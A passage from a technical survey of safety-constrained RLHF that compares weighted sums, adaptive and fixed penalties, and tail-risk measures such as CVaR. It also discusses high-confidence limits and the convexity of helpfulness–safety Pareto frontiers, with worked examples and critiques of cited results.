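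The team tested simpler versions. One fixes the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a weighted sum. The other starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adapts the multiplier for 20 steps, in under an hour, using a cost model from Safe RLHF in place of human judgments. On Safe RLHF's test prompts, the versions with multipliers from 2 to 4 matched or beat nearly all their rivals, but Beaver-v3 did better. Training Beaver-v3 took eight 80 GB processors, while each fixed-multiplier model needed one 96 GB processor.

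The team also varied the limit for the adaptive version:

| Limit on average cost | Measured average cost | Measured helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Each looser limit gave a more helpful and more harmful model, as expected, but the limits predicted the results poorly. Measured cost exceeded the limit in three of the four cases, at least partly because training and testing used different cost models, and loosening the limit by just 0.005 raised helpfulness by 5.7 points. The fixed-multiplier model with $\lambda = 3$ scored −10.60 for cost and 0.14 for helpfulness with the same scorers, so it dominates the first three rows. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that adapting the multiplier greatly improved the model, and I trust the direction of this sweep more than its exact values.

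### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit but drop the adaptive multiplier. Their objective subtracts a fixed penalty $p$ for each unit of average cost above the limit, and nothing below it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - p\,\max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

In the worked example, any penalty above 5 would stop the model at exactly 4 units of harm, because the next unit would gain 5 points and lose more than that to the penalty. A penalty of 4 would be too low, and the model would continue to 6 units. The developer therefore only needs a penalty larger than the gain from the next unit of harm at the limit, whereas a weight has to match that gain.

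Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $p \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the reward. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative reward. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the penalty must be twice as large. In both cases, the "certificate" covers only the average score from a learned cost model, not individual responses, and it holds only if training finds the best policy.

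Choosing the penalty was harder in practice than the theorem suggests. With values between 3 and 10, about half of the responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, remained unsafe. With a value of 30, the cost model classified every response as safe, but many were much less helpful. In theory, too high a penalty should not reduce helpfulness. One likely reason for the loss is that training estimates average cost from small batches, so a batch that happens to have a high average can trigger the full penalty even when the policy is within the limit.

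The team also replaced the cost model. They argue that ranking data can teach a cost model to treat safe responses as harmful, because $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. A safe response that loses many comparisons to safer ones can get a score on the harmful side of zero. Their own model learns from safety labels alone. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, it wrongly flagged 22 of 466 safe responses as harmful, while the original cost model flagged 422. Those figures imply an accuracy of 58% for the original, but Dai and colleagues reported about 86% on their own test data, so the two teams may have used different versions of the model or different cutoffs.

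An experiment with all four combinations separates the two changes. Human evaluators judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (%) | Safe and helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Original | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| New | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6 | 90.3 |

The fixed penalty alone raised safety by 6 percentage points, the new cost model alone by 11, and the two together by nearly 30. The prompts came from the team's own collection, which also supplied the new cost model's training data, so the results probably favor the new model. In a direct comparison on 1,172 prompts, human raters preferred the full method to Safe RLHF by a smaller margin, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness.

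### Choosing between weights and limits

| | Weighted sum | Limit with adaptive multiplier | Limit with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer specifies | A weight on harm | A limit and a step size | A limit and a penalty above the likely price |
| Is the limit met? | There is no limit | On average, if the multiplier settles | Nearly, if the penalty is high enough and training succeeds |
| Stability | Objective never changes | Multiplier and harm can oscillate | Penalty switches on and off near the limit |
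| Cost | One run per weight tried | Often one run per limit, slightly slower | One run per limit, plus runs to choose the penalty |
| A sweep traces | Points whose harm is known only afterwards | Points near chosen levels of average cost | Points near chosen levels of average cost |

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue, partly on practical grounds, that developers should use limits whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They trained a classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. None hit the target. The 14 smallest weights left the probability between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 reached the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the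 closest weight. The paper acknowledges that a finer search between two of the weights might have found one that worked, but each further attempt means another training run. In another example, finding the right weight took seven runs. Adapting the multiplier added only about 2–5% to the time of a run.

None of these tests involved a language model. The paper's other argument, about accountability, applies to language models more directly. Others can check a stated limit, and loosening it is a visible decision. Lowering the weight on harm also permits more harm, but it can look like routine tuning.

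Ramirez and colleagues also give reasons to use weights. A weighted sum works with ordinary training software and often gives acceptable results after a little tuning. Limits are harder to train for because the multiplier can oscillate, and damping the oscillation adds more settings. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) likewise lists oscillation and weakly enforced limits as common problems with these methods. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new requests, though a weight doesn't protect against that either.

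The strongest reason to prefer a weight is that some kinds of harm have no natural threshold, so a limit imposes a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. For example, an average cost-model score of −3 means nothing to anyone who has not studied that particular model. Also, once a policy is safely below a limit, the multiplier falls toward zero and training stops rewarding further reductions in harm, even those that would sacrifice very little helpfulness. Dai and colleagues saw something like this in their third round, when training mostly held harmlessness steady.

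I find the accountability argument more persuasive for serious failures, provided that the published limit is a measured failure rate on a stated population of requests. A limit on a learned score is only a training setting, like a weight. The choice between a weighted sum and a limit matters less for drawing a frontier, because either way the developer has to measure each model's helpfulness and failures after training.

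### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A model can meet a limit on average cost while still giving unsafe responses, and better optimization cannot fix this. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model answers two prompts, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe. This happens because cost scores can be negative, so an emphatic refusal to one user can offset a dangerous answer to another.

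The fixed penalty of Certifiable Safe RLHF does not help here, because it applies to the average and $\max(0, -2.5) = 0$. Peng and colleagues instead remove the negative scores *before* averaging:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C(x,y))\big]$$

The two responses now contribute 0 and 5, which average 2.5, and the penalty can reach zero only if every response is safe. In each training batch, safe responses train the model only for helpfulness, while unsafe ones train it for both helpfulness and lower cost. The weight $\lambda$ rises, up to a cap, as long as unsafe responses keep appearing, and it never falls, so it is not a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory requires some policy to be strictly below the limit, which here is zero, and an average of nonnegative numbers cannot be below zero.

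In one experiment, the team started from a model whose average cost was already under the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average made it no safer, while the new method reduced the number of unsafe responses. They also compared full training runs on two models:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model (%) | Safe, by GPT-4 (%) | Change in helpfulness |
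|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 | +0.16 |

The third row shows compensation clearly. Average cost was almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model rated 23% of the responses unsafe. The rectified method was safer and more helpful than Safe RLHF for both starting models. The Alpaca comparison is less controlled, because it uses the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues released instead of one newly trained under matched conditions. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did, though it mostly judged responses to a different set of prompts. The cost model also supplied the training signal, so its ratings are probably too generous.

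Even this method leaves two problems for rare, serious failures. Training can only penalize failures that occur during training, and a failure that happens once in 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. The penalty is also an average, so one response with a harm score of 50 counts the same as ten with a score of 5. A developer who is more worried about the single catastrophic response needs a measure such as CVaR, which is the average harm score among a stated fraction of the worst responses, such as the worst 1%.

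## Which measure of rare failure to use

A model can have a low average cost and still give many unsafe responses, so the safety axis of a frontier needs a different measure. Several measures are available, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Six measures

Let $p(x)$ be the chance that a model's response to request $x$ is a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. They found that it is often small but above zero, even for attack prompts that the model usually refuses. Their paper supplies the third, fourth and fifth rows of this table, in which $C$ is the cost of a response:

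| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]$ | Mean harm score over all responses |
| Failure probability | $P = \mathbb{E}[p(x)]$ | Chance that the response to one random request fails |
| Worst-query risk | $\max_i\, p(x_i)$ | Failure chance of the most dangerous of $n$ requests |
| Share above a threshold | $\Pr(p(x) > \tau)$ | Share of requests with a failure chance above $\tau$ |
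| Chance of at least one failure | $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p(x_i))$ | Chance that $n$ requests, answered once each, produce any failure |
| CVaR | Mean of $C$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ | How harmful the worst responses are |

Suppose two models both fail on one response in 1,000. The scattered model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each request, while the concentrated model always fails on 0.1% of requests and never on the rest. Both have the same failure probability and the same chance of at least one failure in any number of random requests. But over 10,000 requests, the worst-query risk is 0.1% for the scattered model and almost certainly 100% for the concentrated one. The share of requests with a failure chance above 50% is zero for the scattered model and 0.1% for the concentrated one.

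The difference matters most when someone is trying to cause a failure. An attacker who finds a request that makes the concentrated model fail gets a harmful response every time they send it, and can share it. With the scattered model, the attacker needs about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one harmful response. But the concentrated model is easier to repair, because a filter can block the few requests that cause failures.

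Worst-query risk also tends to rise with the number of requests sampled, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very dangerous request. A reported worst-query risk therefore means little unless the developer also reports that number.

### The arithmetic of scale

A model with failure probability $P$ produces $NP$ failures on average over $N$ requests. If the requests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

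$$1-(1-P)^N \approx 1-e^{-NP}$$

A failure rate of one in a million gives one expected failure over a million requests and a 63% chance of at least one. Over 100,000 requests the chance is 9.5%, and over ten million it is 99.995%. To keep the chance of at least one failure below 1% over a million requests, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million.

The chance of at least one failure is the right measure when a single failure would be a catastrophe. For lesser harms, that chance stops being informative at scale, and the expected number of failures is a better measure. Over a billion requests, a model that fails once in a million and a model that fails once in ten million are both practically certain to fail at least once, but the first is expected to fail about 1,000 times and the second about 100.

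The expected number of failures is also a better measure than the chance of any failure when failures are not independent. Suppose users copy a successful attack from each other, so that failures come in bursts of 100. A rate of one in a million still means one expected failure per million requests, but the chance of any failure in those requests drops from 63% to about 1%, even though each burst harms 100 people.

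### Adding severity with CVaR

CVaR reflects how severe failures are, unlike a count of them. Some papers write the worst 1% as a level of 0.01 and others as 0.99. Papers that score rewards, where higher is better, average the lowest values.

In another invented comparison, the mild model has failures of severity 1 on 1% of its responses, and the severe model has failures of severity 100 on 0.01%. All their other responses have a severity of 0.

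| | Mild model | Severe model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Failure probability | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests | 99.996% | 9.5% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

The severe model looks a hundred times safer when measured by failure probability, but a hundred times more dangerous when measured by CVaR over the worst 0.01% of responses. Average cost and CVaR over the worst 1% are each the same for both models. Among the worst 1% of the severe model's responses, only 1 in 100 is a failure and the rest are harmless, so the cost of 100 per failure averages out to 1.

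CVaR also adds no information beyond the average cost when costs are never negative and at most a fraction $\alpha$ of responses cause any harm, because it then equals the average cost divided by $\alpha$. For example, a developer concerned about failures that occur once in 100,000 responses learns no more about their severity from the average cost of the worst 1% of responses than from the overall average. If the judge only labels responses safe or unsafe, CVaR equals the failure probability divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1, so it adds nothing to the failure probability.

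For calculation and training, researchers usually rewrite CVaR as a minimization. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the version for costs, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C-\eta)\big]\right\}$$

The number $\eta$ is a trial threshold for the tail. Raising it slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by $\Pr(C>\eta)/\alpha$ times that amount. The two changes cancel at the *value at risk*, or VaR, the threshold where a fraction $\alpha$ of responses have $C>\eta$. For the severe model and the worst 1%, the best threshold is 0, and the formula gives $0 + 0.01/0.01 = 1$.

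A common shortcut is to average all the costs at or above the VaR. This works for continuous scores but fails when many responses share the same cost. The severe model's VaR at the 1% level is zero, and every response costs at least zero, so the shortcut averages all of them and gives 0.01 instead of 1.

Failure probability is the best default for the safety axis of a published frontier. Readers can multiply it by the number of requests they expect, and other people can check the judge's decisions. It treats all failures alike, but a developer can report separate rates for, say, serious and catastrophic failures. That would distinguish the mild model from the severe one without anyone having to decide how many small harms equal one catastrophe. CVaR depends on that judgment, so it suits training, which needs a graded score anyway, better than public reporting.

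### Training on the worst responses

A developer can target the tail by limiting CVaR instead of average cost. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes this approach for reinforcement learning in general. The CVaR limit is the same as the limit on average cost at $\alpha = 100\%$, and it becomes a limit on the single worst response as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Pandit and colleagues rejected a limit on every response because they expected the training to be brittle.

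Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, brought CVaR into RLHF. Their method maximizes the average reward $R$ among the lowest-scoring responses:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\big]$$

where a fraction $\alpha$ of rewards fall below $q_\alpha(R)$. Each round works like ordinary RLHF, except that PPO updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring responses in the batch. Early rounds use the whole batch, because a model that sees only its failures has no successes to learn from. Later rounds gradually discard the better responses until only the worst fraction $\alpha$ remains.

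The team tested risk-averse RLHF mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. Results varied considerably across three training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Another task was to continue hostile online comments without toxicity. On the hardest prompts, the score was 1.69 after ordinary RLHF and 2.06 after risk-averse RLHF, with much less variation.

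When the team narrowed the tail from the worst 40% to the worst 20%, average reward on 5,000 test prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.76, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of real text, worsened from 46.3 to 48.6. The risk-averse models had probably moved further from their starting point, gaining reward but losing some fluency.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that accepts $\alpha$ as a setting, so a developer can choose how cautious it should be after training. Their objective is

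$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. Because $G$ is something to maximize, the formula for CVaR flips to $\max_\eta\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\eta-G)]\}$. Each training step draws a set of prompts and risk levels, and a small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each pair. The model then generates several responses, and the update depends on how far each one falls below the threshold. Another small network converts the chosen $\alpha$ into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters.

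As a baseline, the team used the older risk-averse method to train separate models for fixed risk levels. These models show the price of caution most clearly. The results are for Pythia-70M, a very small model, and higher scores are better:

| Task | Trained on | Average over worst 20% | Average over worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Worst 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
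| Avoiding harmful responses | Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful responses | Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

On film reviews, focusing on the tail raised the score for the worst fifth by 0.37 and lowered the broader average by 0.10. Scores varied by about 0.25 across five runs, so the drop in the average could be chance. On the other two tasks, the model trained on the worst 10% did better in both columns. However, each task used only one kind of score, and the safety task measured only harmlessness. A model could do well on it by refusing everything, so we can't tell from this experiment how much helpfulness was lost in exchange for the extra safety.

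The single adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each setting. At the worst 20%, a level it had not seen in training, it scored 8.54 for safety, compared with 8.58 for a separate model trained at that level. It needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time. An independent AI judge preferred the separate model's responses in 56% of comparisons at that level and about 53% at the other levels tested.

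The objective calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages across prompts, which is a weakness when failures are rare. For example, if every failure has a cost of 1, the worst 0.1% of all pooled responses have an average cost of 1 for both the scattered and the concentrated model from earlier. If CVaR is calculated for each prompt and then averaged, the scattered model still gets 1, but the concentrated model gets 0.001, which is its average cost. Training on the averaged version would therefore give concentrated failures no more weight than ordinary training does.

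These experiments also define the tail very broadly. The smallest tail Liu and colleagues trained on was 10% of responses, which is 10,000 times as large as the worst one in 100,000. Targeting that smaller tail directly would take about a million responses per update to include ten from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing $\alpha$. They recommend that developers restrict its range in high-stakes uses, since a user could otherwise choose a less cautious setting.

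### High-confidence limits

A trained model may meet a limit on its test responses by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which adds a margin for sampling error. After training, the model responds to a held-out set of $m$ prompts, and the developer accepts it only if

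$$\bar{C}+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\ \le\ d$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the responses, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the accepted risk of error (about 1.28 for a 10% risk). With 4,000 responses and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is 0.10. If the limit is zero, a model with a measured average of −0.05 fails the test and one with −0.20 passes. Training uses a larger margin to make a pass more likely. If the model fails, the method returns no model.

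In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and an accepted risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. This is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. In single runs on Llama 3.2 3B at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

Helpfulness did not visibly drop. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. A stricter limit cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so this gain probably comes from differences in how well the two training runs went.

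The method's margin covers uncertainty about the *average* cost and shrinks toward zero as the test set grows, so the method does not control the tail, despite its name. Rare, severe failures can also invalidate its guarantee about the average. Suppose the limit is 0.005 and the developer tests the severe model, whose true average cost is 0.01. A sample of 4,000 responses has a 67% chance of containing no failures, in which case the measured average and standard deviation are both zero and the model passes. The test is meant to pass a model over the limit at most 10% of the time, but its formula assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is badly wrong here.

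The paper mentions Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that needs only a known range for the costs. With costs between 0 and 100, it would add a margin of 1.7 to the average. The guarantee would be valid, but no model could meet a limit of 0.005 without hundreds of millions of test responses.

### Comparing whole distributions

Instead of choosing one summary of the costs, a developer can require the new model to be no worse than a reference model at every point of the distribution. This condition is *first-order stochastic dominance*. For every cost level $c$, the new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed it:

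$$\Pr(C_{\text{new}}>c)\ \le\ \Pr(C_{\text{ref}}>c)$$

If a model satisfies this condition, its average cost, its failure probability at any severity cutoff and its CVaR at any level are all no worse than the reference model's. There is then no need to choose among those measures, but many pairs of models can't be compared this way. The mild and severe models can't, for example, because the mild model fails more often while the severe model's failures are worse.

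Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a training method called RAD on this idea. It ranks the responses of each model by cost, compares responses of equal rank, and requires the improvements to add up to at least $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at rank $q$, so $Q(0.99)$ is the cost that 99% of responses do not exceed. The weight $w(q)$ sets how much each part of the distribution counts. Equal weights give the average cost, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives CVaR.

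This constraint is weaker than dominance because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose a new model's costs are 20 lower than the reference model's for the safest 99% of responses and 100 higher for the worst 1%. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 19.8, which exceeds the team's $\kappa$ of 10, so the new model meets the constraint. The paper guarantees that risk falls by $\kappa$ only if no rank gets worse, a condition that, according to the paper, is typically almost met by the end of training.

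They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared them with Safe RLHF under a matching limit. The cost model judged 55% of the starting model's responses safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's. For three of the weightings, the results were as follows, with the last two columns showing how often GPT-4o-mini found RAD's response less or more harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests:

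| RAD weighting | Safe, by cost model (%) | Less harmful than Safe RLHF (%) | More harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Worst 10% only | 97 | 28.6 | 24.9 |
| Rising steadily toward the worst ($3q^2$) | 96 | 30.4 | 20.7 |

The CVaR version, which weights the worst 10%, achieved only about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction in average cost and had a lower helpfulness score from the reward model. The version with steadily rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. It also had a clearer advantage on HarmBench, where the CVaR version's lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. The HarmBench comparisons count how often one response is less harmful than another, so they do not directly measure the tail either.

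### When the cost model is wrong in the tail

All of these training methods rely on a learned cost model, which is likely to be least reliable in the tail because serious failures are rare in its training data. Selecting the highest-scoring responses also selects the cost model's worst overestimates. Suppose 0.1% of responses are dangerous, and the cost model gives top scores to all of them but also to 1% of the safe ones. About 91% of the top-scoring responses are then safe, and training on the tail mostly teaches the fine-tuned model to avoid harmless behavior.

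The false alarms Pandit and colleagues found in the original Safe RLHF cost model are errors of this kind. The cost model rated 906 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model harmful, but human experts' verdicts on the 1,000 responses imply that at least 628 of those 906 (69%) were safe. In one of the paper's examples, the cost model gave a high harm score to a response that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith, apparently because the response mentioned lock picking. As before, a difference in version or cutoff may explain some of these errors.

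Missing a harmful response is more dangerous than raising a false alarm, because a harmful response with a low score never enters the tail and training never corrects it. The team's own cost model raised far fewer false alarms than the original model, but the responses it passed were about as likely to be unsafe. The experts judged about 9% of passed responses unsafe for both models (8 of 94 for the original and 72 of 786 for the team's).

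Human ratings can correct for some of this. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts a cutoff on the machine's harm score. People first rate several responses to each of a set of prompts. For each possible cutoff, the method finds each prompt's worst human rating among the responses with machine scores below the cutoff. It then calculates the CVaR of those ratings and adds a margin for sampling error. It chooses the loosest cutoff for which this total stays within the target both at that cutoff and at every stricter one. In use, the model generates responses until one scores below the chosen cutoff.

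The guarantee holds even if the machine scores are poor, provided that the rated sample is large and future prompts come from the same population. Poor scores do increase the number of attempts needed to produce an acceptable response. If only a quarter of the responses to a prompt fall below the cutoff, the model needs four attempts on average. In tests with 10,000 prompts and Llama 2 7B, the method kept CVaR within its targets, and the number of attempts rose as the machine scores diverged from the human ratings. However, the "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the machine scores from a deliberately biased version of it. The narrowest tail tested was the worst 10%. Applying the method to the worst 0.01% would require human ratings for about 100,000 prompts to include ten from the tail.

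A developer can still train with an imperfect cost model, since even a noisy score can move the fine-tuned model to a better operating point. To measure that point, the developer needs labels from people, or from a judge that people have checked, on a sample that includes responses the cost model rated safe.

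## Frontiers with dents and the points that weighted sums miss

A weight on harm and a limit on harm can lead to different models when the frontier has a dent. On such a *non-convex frontier*, at least one undominated point lies inside the straight line joining two others. Suppose a developer has three models, with higher scores better on both measures:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
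| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

None of these models dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, A scores $10w$, B scores 4 and C scores $10(1-w)$. At every weight, A or C scores at least 5, so B never has the highest score, no matter how many weights a developer tries.

Requiring safety of at least 4 selects B, because A is ruled out and B is more helpful than C. A method with an adaptive multiplier would still miss B, because it maximizes a weighted sum at each step. The sum is helpfulness plus the multiplier times the safety above 4. The method would alternate between A and C around a multiplier of 1, where both score 6 and B scores 4. A fixed penalty for falling short of the limit can select B. At 2 points per missing unit of safety, A scores $10-8=2$, B scores 4 and C scores 0.

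### Mixing two models

Now suppose the developer keeps A and C and tosses a fair coin to choose which one answers each request. Average helpfulness and average safety are both 5, so the mixture beats B on both. Any split that sends between 40% and 60% of requests to A dominates B. Under the safety limit of 4, the best split sends 60% to A and scores (6, 4), which is 2 points more helpful than B.

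A single model can reproduce the coin flip by responding as A would half the time and as C would the other half, but it must choose once per response. Suppose a response has two sentences and counts as helpful only if both answer the request, and as safe only if both decline. A model that chooses separately for each sentence answers fully a quarter of the time and declines fully a quarter of the time, so it scores (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than B. Language models can avoid this because each word they produce depends on the words before it, so a model that has started to answer can continue answering. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows more generally that, when decisions are made in many steps, one policy can produce whole sequences with the same probabilities as a mixture of two policies, so its expected score is exactly the weighted average of theirs.

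### The convexity theorem

The coin works because an expected score is a plain sum over response probabilities. If $D(x)$ is the share of requests that are $x$, and $r_i(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ on objective $i$, then

$$J_i(\pi)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

Mixing two policies in proportions $q$ and $1-q$ therefore mixes their scores in the same proportions. If the developer can use every stochastic policy, these mixtures are available, so every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable. A set with this property is *convex*. Every point on the edge of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

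Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved this convexity for reinforcement learning. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, added that with finitely many situations and actions the set has flat sides and corners, and that weighted sums with positive weights reach every Pareto optimal policy and no others. For long-run average costs, Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, report that each corner is a deterministic policy, which always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the policies at neighboring corners differ in a single situation. In the earlier example with chemistry, dose and lock questions, the best policy likewise mixed two fixed rules that differed only on dose questions.

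Adding a limit on average cost does not create dents, because a mixture of two policies that meet the limit also meets it. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the achievable set stays convex under such limits. The KL penalty does not create dents either, because a mixture's divergence from the starting model is at most the average of the two policies' divergences.

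The theorem can fail for deterministic policies, such as always outputting the model's most probable next word. However, restricting the choice to deterministic policies may make little difference if requests are varied and no single request is very common. For example, a model that responds to half of all requests as A would and to the other half as C would also scores about (5, 5), without randomizing.

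Even where the theorem holds, a weighted sum may be a poor way to choose a particular point. When the weights are equal, every mixture of A and C has the same weighted sum, so training can return any of them, as with the dose questions.

### Why some papers say that weighted sums fail

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that fixed weights "provably" miss the dented parts of a frontier, and that this matters especially for language models because the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is non-convex. For the first claim it cites two reviews, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). Both reviews also explain that when stochastic policies are available, mixing the policies that weighted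 sums find is enough to build the whole frontier. This non-convexity makes training harder, but it does not by itself dent the set of achievable scores.

In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion for language models. They prove that weighted sums recover essentially the entire frontier if the model can represent every distribution of responses and training finds the best policy for each weight. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems too optimistic for a real fine-tuning run.

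A real network can represent only some policies, especially when developers train just a small set of added parameters. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that weighted sums can miss parts of the frontier for a restricted class of networks, and that choosing at random between two networks removes the dents. The model that decides sentence by sentence is an extreme case of this restriction. Training can also fail to find the best policy for a given weight, which leaves apparent dents that a better run would fill.

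Developers also have reasons to release one model even when a mixture would score better on average. Serving two models takes more memory, and users may object if whether they get help is random. An attacker can resend a request until it reaches A, the less safe model. If each model is equally likely to be chosen, three attempts reach A at least once with a probability of 87.5%. Choosing a model according to the request, as Conformal Arbitrage does, can avoid some of these problems. If the developer rules out mixing and no single model can imitate the mixture, B is a reasonable compromise that a sweep of weights will not find.

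### Tail measures under mixing

The convexity theorem covers expected values, which include average cost and the failure probability. It does not cover CVaR, the average cost of the worst responses. In this invented example, every failure has a severity of 1:

| Model | Helpfulness | Failure probability | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 70 | 2% | 1 |
| Middle | 60 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Cautious | 50 | 0% | 0 |
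| Fair coin between bold and cautious | 60 | 1% | 1 |

Choosing the model by coin flip gives half the bold model's failure probability but the same CVaR. The worst 1% of all responses consists of the worst 2% of the bold model's half of the traffic, and those responses are all failures. So the bold model dominates the mixture on helpfulness and CVaR.

Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves the general rule that a mixture's CVaR, which the paper calls expected shortfall, is never below the weighted average of the original models' CVaRs. The two are equal when the models' tails begin at the same loss. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) explains why this is consistent with the familiar result that diversification reduces CVaR. An investor who holds half of each of two assets averages their losses, which reduces variability,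 while tossing a coin between two models exposes each user to the full risk of one of them. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) proves the same contrast for a broader class of risk measures.

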